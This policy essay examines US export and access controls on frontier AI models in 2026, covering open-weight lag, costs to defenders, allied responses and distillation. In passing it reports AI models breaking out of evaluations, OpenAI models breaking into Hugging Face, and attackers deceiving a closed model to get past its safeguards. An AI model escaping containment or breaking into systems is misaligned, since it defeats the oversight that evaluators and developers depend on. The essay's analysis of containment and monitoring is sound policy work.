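| AISI, hacking, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from Mythos 5's release in June to open weights in November |

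In June, the US government forced Mythos 5 offline as a danger to national security. Five months later, as the last row shows, anyone could download a model that was about as good at hacking. Epoch AI judged Mythos 5 only modestly better on hacking tests than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld in April. On that basis, the defenders in Project Glasswing had roughly seven months before comparable abilities became freely available.

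These figures are an upper limit on the lag caused by American access controls. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, so they would probably have trailed somewhat even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. Nobody has worked out how much of the lag comes from restricting access. AISI also thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models, because it did little to bring out their full capabilities.

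Downloadable models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind the frontier stays the same. The two Astra models completed AISI's hardest range, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do. If the lag holds, a downloadable model will be able to complete it by about mid-2027. That model may also be cheap to run. Using advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

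### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to keep powerful software from foreigners before. In the early 1990s its export law treated strong encryption as a munition, so American companies sold weaker versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Investigators dropped their case over the release after about three years without bringing charges. Meanwhile MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weaker encryption made for export.

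Critics of AI controls expect the same result as with encryption, because model weights are also files. Leicht replies that states can reach the chips and data centres behind AI, and that a government with the best AI could use it to watch for rivals, monitor where chips go and extend its lead. Control over AI might then become more stable over time, which was never possible with encryption.

Leicht's reply is convincing about training. A programmer could write PGP at home, but training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and officials can find the buildings that house them. The reply is less convincing once a developer has published the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy would need more than a terabyte of memory. That is too much for a laptop, but people could still run it on rented servers, and Leicht expects today's most dangerous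 abilities to reach consumer hardware eventually.

Control also depends on which data centres a state can reach. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China together control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Washington can stop Anthropic with a letter, but it has no such power over Moonshot AI, which built Kimi K3 after nearly four years of American chip controls. One government can slow the spread of AI much more effectively than it could slow encryption, but preventing the spread altogether would take at least two governments with the same aim.

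### Which threats control can reduce

Strict control works best against criminals who could not build a capable model themselves. As long as the strongest models stay closed, these criminals have to get past safeguards and avoid detection by the developer. Evidence from 2026 suggests this protection lasts four to seven months for any given level of hacking ability. Each new generation of closed models starts the period again, but does not withdraw what is already available.

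Strict control is less effective against capable states. China's own developers are only months behind, and the group behind the 2025 campaign used a closed American model by lying to it. Keeping models closed still makes such a group easier to catch. A state with no frontier developers of its own has to wait longer for a capable model, but only until a good enough open-weight one appears.

Access rules do almost nothing to stop models from breaking out of tests, because the people running the tests already have permission to use them. Better containment can reduce that risk, and it still helps after a competitor publishes a model. After its own incident, AISI began building monitoring that can block an agent while it runs, along with tighter limits on internet access. Any developer could do the same without waiting for a government to decide who may use its models.

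A few months' delay in access helps some defenders more than others. The maintainers of a major browser can fix a flaw and send the update to most users within weeks. But a hospital with old equipment and a small technical staff may need years, and by then the model that found the flaw will be free to download.

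## What does heavy-handed control cost the country that imposes it?

Holding back a model helps defenders only if they can use it in the meantime. When the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, security teams lost both models along with everyone else. The order also interrupted research at Anthropic and gave its customers a reason to consider other providers. Officials explained so little that hardly anyone outside the government could judge whether the order's benefits outweighed these harms.

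### Defenders lose a tool that attackers can replace

On 14 June, two days after the order, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 from current and former heads of corporate security and 21 from chief executives. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They accepted that some restrictions might be needed, but only as far as public safety required.

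The signatories reasoned that when the government withdraws a model, law-abiding companies stop using it, while criminals and foreign spies switch to another. Like Anthropic, they argued that other models could do the code review that had alarmed officials. They also thought the Chinese government probably had better models than the public ones.

But if other models are nearly as good, defenders can switch to them too. Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter's claims contradicted each other and that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and the order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so Project Glasswing partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. The letter makes a good case that the order did little to stop attackers, but a weaker case that it did much harm to defenders.

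The harm would be greater if the withdrawn model were far ahead of the alternatives. Attackers would also lose more, so the net effect would depend on whether attackers or defenders had been making better use of the model. In June defenders probably had been, since Anthropic had chosen Mythos 5's users and had set Fable 5 to refuse even many harmless security requests.

Export law had threatened defensive work before. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) describes how the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added "intrusion software" to its control list in 2013. The definition was so vague that it covered the tools companies use to test their own defences. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after researchers and industry objected. They could object in time because the department had published the proposal first, whereas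 in 2026 the security industry learned of the order when the models went offline.

Supporters of control reply that the government can restrict a model and still supply it to trusted defenders. In a May letter, members of the House of Representatives urged Cairncross to expand such "controlled defensive access" (U.S. House, 2026). A few well-chosen partners can protect many people, because the maker of an operating system can fix a flaw once for everyone who uses it. However, this does not help a water company with flaws in software it wrote or configured itself.

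A trusted-partner scheme also needs competent management, and in June the government struggled to give its own defenders access. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, got full access to Mythos Preview about two months after Anthropic announced it, but still had no clear guidance from the White House, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A week later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

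By late summer, both industry and government were describing the problem as a shortage of time. More than a hundred companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned of a narrow "defenders' window" (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*). Some of them sell the tools they were urging others to adopt. Two weeks later Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke of governments "buying time" (Starks, 2026, *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). He also said that AI had exposed old security problems more than it had created new ones. If so, much of the time gained has to go on ordinary repairs, and a wide range of organisations need good tools to make them.

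### Research under guard

The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some of them had built the models and still maintained them, according to *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, a column by Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations. The company therefore lost the help of some of its experts just as it was trying to fix the safeguards that had worried officials. Commerce exempted these employees after two weeks. A longer ban would have given them a good reason to work in another country.

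The effects of strict secrecy take longer to appear. To protect model weights from a capable foreign state, a developer has to limit who can work with its newest model, which experiments they can run and what data they can take out. Researchers wait for approvals and can discuss results with fewer colleagues. They may also be unable to use the newest model as an assistant, which holds them back more as models get better at research.

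These limits slow all research, which people who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome, but the limits may slow safety research the most. Nobody has a general theory of how to make a very capable model safe, so much of the work consists of experiments on the strongest model available, such as trying out a training method or checking whether a monitoring system detects when the model misbehaves. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can require exporting large amounts of data that might reveal something about the weights.

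Safety research would not necessarily suffer more than capabilities research, because capabilities researchers need the strongest models too. A developer could also give its safety staff priority. But when approvals are scarce, a company in a close race will be tempted to give them to the work that brings in customers.

Independent evaluators have even less control over their access. RUSI found that evaluators need deeper access as models become more sophisticated, but neither companies nor governments have agreed on how much is enough. Developers are also wary of giving the EU's AI Office access to their models, because it is their regulator.

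The main defence of strict security is that nobody can take back stolen weights. It is reasonable to accept slower research to prevent the theft of a model that could do extreme harm. That justifies locking up the weights, but not stopping a foreign employee from using a model that hundreds of millions of people could use the week before. A government that also wants to restrict use has to show that use by the people it excludes is dangerous.

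### Unpredictable releases and nervous customers

A developer can plan around a strict rule if it knows the rule in advance. After the Fable 5 order, Leicht wrote, "no sane AI developer" would risk simply releasing a frontier model. Leicht also expects delays that nobody formally orders, because once officials have four weeks to examine a model, they can stretch out the tests or return a call on Monday instead of Friday.

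Customers face uncertainty too. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might need controls on every internal tool or automated agent that sends data to a restricted model, and that future frontier models could bring the same duties. A cautious customer might choose an older model, or an open-weight one that nobody can switch off. Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, worried in a July letter to Lutnick that American companies were "increasingly relying on Chinese AI models". Fear of losing access may partly explain this, but low prices could explain it equally well.

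Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that measures like the June order could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). It warned more strongly of possible "material revenue losses" from events in February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic thought that dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also told investors that its views on AI safety might provoke "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

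Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings describe what could happen rather than what did. The Pentagon's move away from Anthropic was a definite loss. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models (Fortune, 2026). But it had been moving them since its quarrel with Anthropic over military use, which began months before the export controls.

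Anthropic's revenue does not show what effect the June order had either, because too many other things could have slowed its growth. Revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by the company's standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) offers several explanations, including strong competition from OpenAI, unpopular versions of Anthropic's cheaper Opus model, and Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it had adopted to study jailbreaks.

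The available estimates of the order's financial effect are forecasts. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares predictions made before, during and after the shutdown. The late IPO date and low valuation are the pessimistic ends of ranges meant to contain the actual result 80% of the time.

| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June | 1 July |
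|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of the share sale | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Late date | May 2027 | April 2028 | Some time in 2027 |
| Median company value 90 days after the sale | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Low value | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |

The order hardly changed the central forecasts. FutureSearch attributes the small rise in median value to an unrelated share sale by SpaceX, and it left its revenue forecast for May 2027 at $93 billion a year. The pessimistic cases became much worse because investors now knew that the government could switch off the company's best product. These cases mostly recovered once Commerce lifted the controls.

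These are one forecaster's judgements, but later events fit them. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, and the Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. The June order may have lowered the price investors were willing to pay, but it clearly did not stop them from buying. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune that anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to step in. A large company can absorb that risk more easily than a start-up whose only product depends on one model.

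### Favoured companies and dependent ones

Heavy-handed control also affects competition between developers. While Fable 5 was offline, GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* argues that this gave OpenAI an advantage, even though GPT-5.5 had once completed the same simulated attack on a company as Mythos Preview. The advantage did not last, because two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

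Being close to the government could give a developer a more durable advantage. RUSI points out that giving officials early access may help a developer win government contracts and make it harder for rivals to catch up. Being named a trusted partner may also be worth a good deal of money. Large companies can afford secure buildings, security-cleared staff and people to deal with officials. A small developer may have none of these, however good its model is.

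Heavy-handed control could lead to regulatory capture, though RUSI is more concerned about officials gaining control over what companies sell than about the usual form, in which an industry gains control over its regulators. Because developers and governments share no standard for access, each company negotiates alone. OpenAI, Google and others mostly kept quiet during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and sought their own deals. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. RUSI thinks developers could resist such pressure better if they followed a common standard.

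The two kinds of capture can reinforce each other. A company gives officials the access they want and gains a status that its competitors lack, so neither side has much reason to complain, while smaller developers and customers are left worse off. Officials can reasonably say that models differ and need separate tests, but that does not justify negotiating separate rules in private.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot check

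Members of Congress have had to rely on the press for basic facts about how the government handles frontier models. In late June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, wrote to two White House officials about the reported instruction to CAISI, the government's testing body, to stop publishing its results (Budd, 2026). It was also hard to tell who was in charge. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August about access to AI models went to six officials across the State Department, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the White House.

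Courts can review such decisions, but slowly. Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's supply-chain label was still unresolved in late October, eight months after the dispute began. According to Nolan, a district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The Fable 5 order lasted less than three weeks, so a government can impose and lift a short shutdown long before a judge decides whether it was legal.

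Officials can brief members of Congress in secret, and judges can examine classified evidence in private. Both safeguards are useful, but a senator who hears a classified claim about a model usually can't take it to an independent expert who might know it is wrong.

Secrecy can also make the arrangement hard to undo. Leicht argues that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies can say that only they know enough to make decisions, and outsiders cannot test that claim. Leicht also predicts that officials who overreach will keep some of the new power. The June order fits that prediction so far, since Commerce can still bring the controls back.

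There are exceptions. Commerce withdrew its rule on intrusion software, the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, and Leicht notes that CAISI regained influence after it had seemed nearly defunct. In the first two cases, critics could attack a published text. These two cases are weak evidence that governments find public controls easier to abandon than secret ones.

People who want faster AI development and people who want safer AI have different reasons to object to heavy-handed control. Leicht, who sympathises with both, says the first group thinks security agencies underestimate how much good AI could do. The second fears that officials will sacrifice safety when they want a model deployed quickly for political reasons. Safety advocates also value outside investigators. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the independent research groups Redwood Research and METR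 examined what had gone wrong, and many advocates would have trusted an intelligence agency much less with the job.

In September a coalition wrote to the administration about publishing its framework for frontier models (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group that often favours regulation, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that often opposes it. Such groups would probably disagree about what the rules should contain, but they all need to know what the rules are. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement of 12 June, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

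### Why governments neglect these costs

An official who wants to avoid blame has good reason to restrict too much. If someone attacks a bank using a model that officials allowed, the victim and date will be known, and Congress will ask who approved the release. But probably nobody will ever know if a small security firm misses a flaw it would have found with a model that officials withheld.

Specific agencies are also responsible for addressing the threats. The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to cover, and the Commerce Department controls exports. Heavy-handed control harms researchers, hospitals, software companies and ordinary users, but no single agency has the job of adding up the harm. Much of it is also slow to appear. Froman expects the harm from failing to find a better system, such as cyberattacks or slower productivity growth, to compound over time.

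Leicht thinks the public will make the same mistake. In each crisis, people will see a clear danger, be grateful that somebody is acting, and only later notice how much power has moved. RUSI adds that focusing on the newest models can distract from basic measures, such as proper login controls and phishing protection, which would help whichever model an attacker used.

Some of those who bear the costs are well placed to object. Anthropic had money and lawyers, and the security industry produced its open letter within two days. But both had a commercial interest in access, so officials could easily discount what they said. People who each have less at stake are unlikely to organise, and an order that takes effect immediately gives them no chance to comment beforehand.

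## How do allies and other states respond when access is cut?

Foreign governments had even less say in the June order than American hospitals or small firms. But unlike most other users, they could spend public money to reduce their dependence on American models. Political scientists have a theory about why states try to reduce such dependence, and the histories of the atomic bomb and satellite navigation show how much effort they will put into it.

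### How a chokepoint works

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponised interdependence". Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because people gain most by joining the network that others already use. Most large banks, for example, send payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service in Belgium. A state with power over a hub can shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). After 2001 the United States searched SWIFT's records for terrorist financing, and American and European pressure later led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

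Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a few models and the cloud services that run them. The June order used the chokepoint effect. The panopticon effect is also possible, because a developer can usually see what its customers send, which might include a bank's source code or a ministry's draft policy. Developers need some of this monitoring to catch attackers, but a foreign government has to rely on both the company and American law to protect what it sends.

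When a state uses a hub against others, they learn that it could do so again. Woodward and Rogoyski write that coercion encourages others to stop relying on the hub, and that repeated coercion makes this happen faster.

The June order does not fully fit the theory, because Washington was not trying to coerce its allies. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that officials barely considered them and that their loss of access was a side effect of a domestic dispute. This may worry allies even more than deliberate pressure would, because there is no demand they could concede to in exchange for access.

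### What foreign governments said

Foreign officials were already worried in April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. ORF Middle East, a think tank, reports that Germany's central bank called publicly for European access and that India's finance minister held an emergency meeting with financial regulators. A Singaporean minister told parliament not to assume that "we will always have early access to every frontier model".

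In June, people lost access to a model they were already using. "This is something that we have always known, but never really felt," the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Australia's defence minister, however, described the controls as "teething problems", according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney.

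Five days after the shutdown, G7 leaders met AI executives in Evian, France. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, President Emmanuel Macron welcomed America's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) adds that he explored supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners". An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought Macron was also trying to "play China off of the U.S." to gain leverage.

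The Commerce Department lifted the controls two weeks later without fully explaining why, so it is hard to tell whether these appeals helped.

### Plans older than the shutdown

Some of the best-known European responses began before the order. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days earlier. The package aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, and envisages about €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Nolan reports that the Commission had not decided where the money would come from, and that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

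Britain had also already launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI firms in April, and a consortium of British companies was building an open-weight national model for release in late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the consortium is training the model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The model may be useful to the British government, but it will not replace Fable 5.

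France announced €655 million for AI in mid-June, a sum that Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory compared with American spending.

The shutdown strengthened the case for these plans but did not settle whether Europe should build frontier models at all. By October the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was leaning towards using AI rather than building the most advanced models, according to *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, responded with an essay called "Build or surrender". The head of the German translation company DeepL agreed with Mensch, saying "We need our own models" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). But Max Junestrand, whose Swedish company Legora sells legal software, thought a competitive European frontier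 laboratory was unrealistic. At the end of November an EU envoy still said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, 2026, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*).

### Who actually switched?

Rival suppliers reacted much faster than governments. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, insist that none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the timing and the advertising, but a competitive model takes longer than a few days to develop, so the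 work must have begun before the shutdown. The launches show only that suppliers expected demand.

GLM-5.2 soon lost its lead in hacking tests to Kimi K3, and by the end of the year both had stronger successors. But Chinese open-weight models as a group have gained users. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models, Chinese models had under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. ORF Middle East put their share at over 45 per cent in April 2026, and Graylin and Rosenwasser put it at about 61 per cent of usage among the top models by the start of July. The April and July figures may not be strictly comparable, but most of the growth came before the shutdown. OpenRouter's customers can also switch to lower-priced models more easily than a bank with a long contract can.

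One documented switch shows how much price matters. *造，还是投降？*, by the Chinese institute TOP创新区研究院 (2026), reports that in autumn 2026 a Mistral customer halved its costs by replacing Mistral's models with Qwen, GLM and Kimi running on European servers. The customer gained some independence, but it left the company that Europeans had hoped would free them from foreign AI.

In August, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026) described Mistral as more appealing after the shutdown, but still behind the frontier and reliant on American technology. In October, its Large 4 model moved France into third place for model capability, according to *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026). Anthropic's revenue, meanwhile, kept growing after the shutdown. Some foreign customers could have left without it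 showing in the total, but there is little evidence so far that many did.

### The price of a frontier model

A state that wants full protection from a cutoff needs its own frontier model. Leicht estimates that a group of democracies could build one for about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
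| Measures to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up by leaving American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector | $25 billion |
| Rented chips and existing public supercomputers, to start work early | $25 billion |
| Energy, power generation and grid improvements | $13 billion |
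| American AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that the figures could be far off but trusts their order of magnitude. The total is large but not absurd for a group of rich countries. Brookings, an American think tank, expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone.

Washington could be a bigger obstacle than money, because the project would need American chips and a government that fears foreign use of Fable 5 has a reason not to help foreigners build an equivalent. Leicht's coalition would respond by threatening to withhold things that American chip companies need, above all the Dutch lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. That threat would work only if the members stayed together while Washington offered each a separate deal. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia might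 join, but doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with the United States.

Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI, that a six-month delay would add at least another $100 billion and that the project would probably never happen.

Leicht also rejects the cheaper idea of a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. In Leicht's view, a weaker model will not be enough if Washington restricts access to the best ones, and if it does not, countries can import them. guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it could become "a case for doing nothing". The worry is fair, because Leicht's two scenarios leave out a short interruption like the one in June, when a slightly weaker model would have kept most work going. In another essay, Leicht himself suggests that European allies could keep a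 developer like Mistral as a joint fallback.

### Why full independence is out of reach

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude more firmly that an individual state would struggle to build its own frontier model. The cost of the final training run for such a model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and a single run should cost over $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3 billion to $5 billion and needs up to 180 megawatts of power. A newcomer also lacks the leading laboratories' know-how, which is hard to buy.

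Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's. But the leaders will have better models by then, and the state's adversaries may too.

National AI programmes have mostly changed the form of states' dependence on other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of such programmes in which about 70 per cent of projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly spent about $148 billion on AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips and has accepted American limits on its cooperation with China. Even the United States depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

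Leicht agrees that no single country could build a frontier model, so the two analyses differ mainly over whether a coalition is worth considering.

### Cheaper kinds of insurance

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run capable open-weight models on its own machines, for government and critical infrastructure, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and staff to test and operate the systems would cost tens of millions a year. The country would need to store the weights itself and own enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips.

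Allies that fall back on Chinese open-weight models still depend on foreign decisions, because China could stop publishing its best models. American officials have also reportedly considered restricting these models. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) points out that if allies had to follow suit, one government would control both their main supply and their fallback. Downloading the weights also does not reveal how the developer trained the model, so hidden flaws may remain.

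**Trading data-centre sites for access.** Leicht prefers this option, in which a country offers an American developer a site with about a gigawatt of power, ready within one to two years, and the developer promises to sell in that country whatever it sells in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a centre that size at nearly $40 billion, but Leicht hopes American companies would pay for it. The host mainly offers speed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost even a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime.

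The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting off its host. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble in December 2025 after American negotiators brought up food safety standards. But Leicht knew of no existing deal that guaranteed equal access, and such a guarantee would not have helped in June, when Americans lost Fable 5 too. Caffarra (2026) objects in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that Europe is being asked to accept almost any terms for models it may not need.

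States can respond by pooling capacity. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, part of it for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American cluster with about 550,000. The EU would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. Smaller states can also share warnings and emergency response teams, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends. This costs far less and helps them cope with attacks whichever model they use.

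### The British bomb

Britain helped to develop the atomic bomb and then lost access to the results. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and many later joined the Manhattan Project under a 1943 agreement. In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. But they kept both agreements secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which stopped American officials from sharing nuclear weapons information even with allies.

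In January 1947 Clement Attlee's government secretly decided to build a British bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain tested the weapon in October 1952 and hydrogen bombs in 1957. In 1958 Congress relaxed the law, and the two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation.

This history shows that a close ally may duplicate a strategic technology at great expense, and that success can help it regain access. The Act may not have been the only cause of the British programme, however. Attlee's government had already approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, and ministers also wanted the bomb for Britain's standing in the world.

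Copying was also easier for Britain than it would be for most countries shut out of frontier AI. Penney and his colleagues had helped to build the American weapon, whereas using Fable 5 teaches people very little about how to train it. Engineers who leave American laboratories are more like Penney's team, and Leicht's project would depend on hiring them. A bomb also remains useful for decades, while a model that matched Fable 5 would soon fall behind. Britain built its own warheads but later bought American missiles to carry them.

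### Satellite navigation

GPS is a closer parallel, because it was an ongoing service that foreigners used and one government controlled. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. It stopped doing so in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make others build alternatives, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived its older system, GLONASS.

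The United States had already improved the civilian GPS signal when European governments approved the development of their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, in 2002 despite American objections. Galileo began offering services in 2016. China started BeiDou in the 1990s, joined the Galileo project for a time, and completed its own worldwide system in 2020. Both cases suggest that lifting the controls on Fable 5 will not by itself restore trust.

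But Galileo did not lead Europeans to abandon GPS. Modern phones combine signals from several systems, so Europe gained a backup and most people noticed no change. European governments also wanted a stronger space industry, so fear of losing GPS access was only part of their motive. Europe could take fourteen years because satellite navigation still did much the same job when Galileo arrived, whereas a frontier model that took that long would be worthless. The most realistic equivalent of Galileo in AI is probably a fallback that customers can switch to quickly, even if it is somewhat worse.

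### Why dependence may last

Countries can distrust American AI suppliers and still have no better alternative. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that most countries should keep importing American models, because companies with weaker AI will lose business to foreign competitors. A government that forces companies to use a domestic model puts them at a constant disadvantage to protect them against a rare event. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries can compete, and even lead, in using frontier AI.

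European investors seem to agree about where the best AI is. *Europe faces four major challenges in pursuit of AI sovereignty* (Shao, 2026) quotes Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, as saying that Europeans' savings are financing AI but "most of the money is flowing to the United States". Mensch replies that dependence is expensive too. By his count, European companies already pay American cloud and software suppliers more than €260 billion a year, and AI suppliers could also raise prices or withdraw models.

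The argument for staying with American models is strongest where a small difference in ability matters, such as finding flaws in a power company's software before an attacker does. It is much weaker for summarising documents or answering customers, which cheaper open-weight models already do well enough. Heavy-handed control may therefore drive away American companies' ordinary foreign customers first, while allied security agencies, which most need the best models, stay dependent on American suppliers.

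Leicht still thinks imports are the better choice, but says two things would change that: Washington blocking deals that trade data centres for access, and allied governments becoming willing to pay for their own frontier model.

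## Does denial lead rivals to copy, smuggle and steal?

An ally that loses access to a model can complain, find another supplier or try to build its own. A rival may also copy or steal the model. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) made this argument to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier that it was withholding Mythos Preview. China could not try the model, so Lohn said "they have to steal it" to find out what it could do.

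When a model is on sale, a rival can learn a good deal about it for the price of a subscription. Taking it off the market removes that cheap option but not the rival's curiosity. Lohn also pointed out that the developers of such models hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which any spy agency would like to have. In the testimony, Lohn supported early access for defenders and called for much better security at AI companies, but did not conclude that Anthropic should sell Mythos to everyone.

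### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, does not require breaking into the other developer's systems. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work. The most useful training material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a coding test, compared with 71.8 per cent for one trained on summaries of that reasoning.

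AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Chinese researchers have written openly about distilling American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers in Shanghai described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model.

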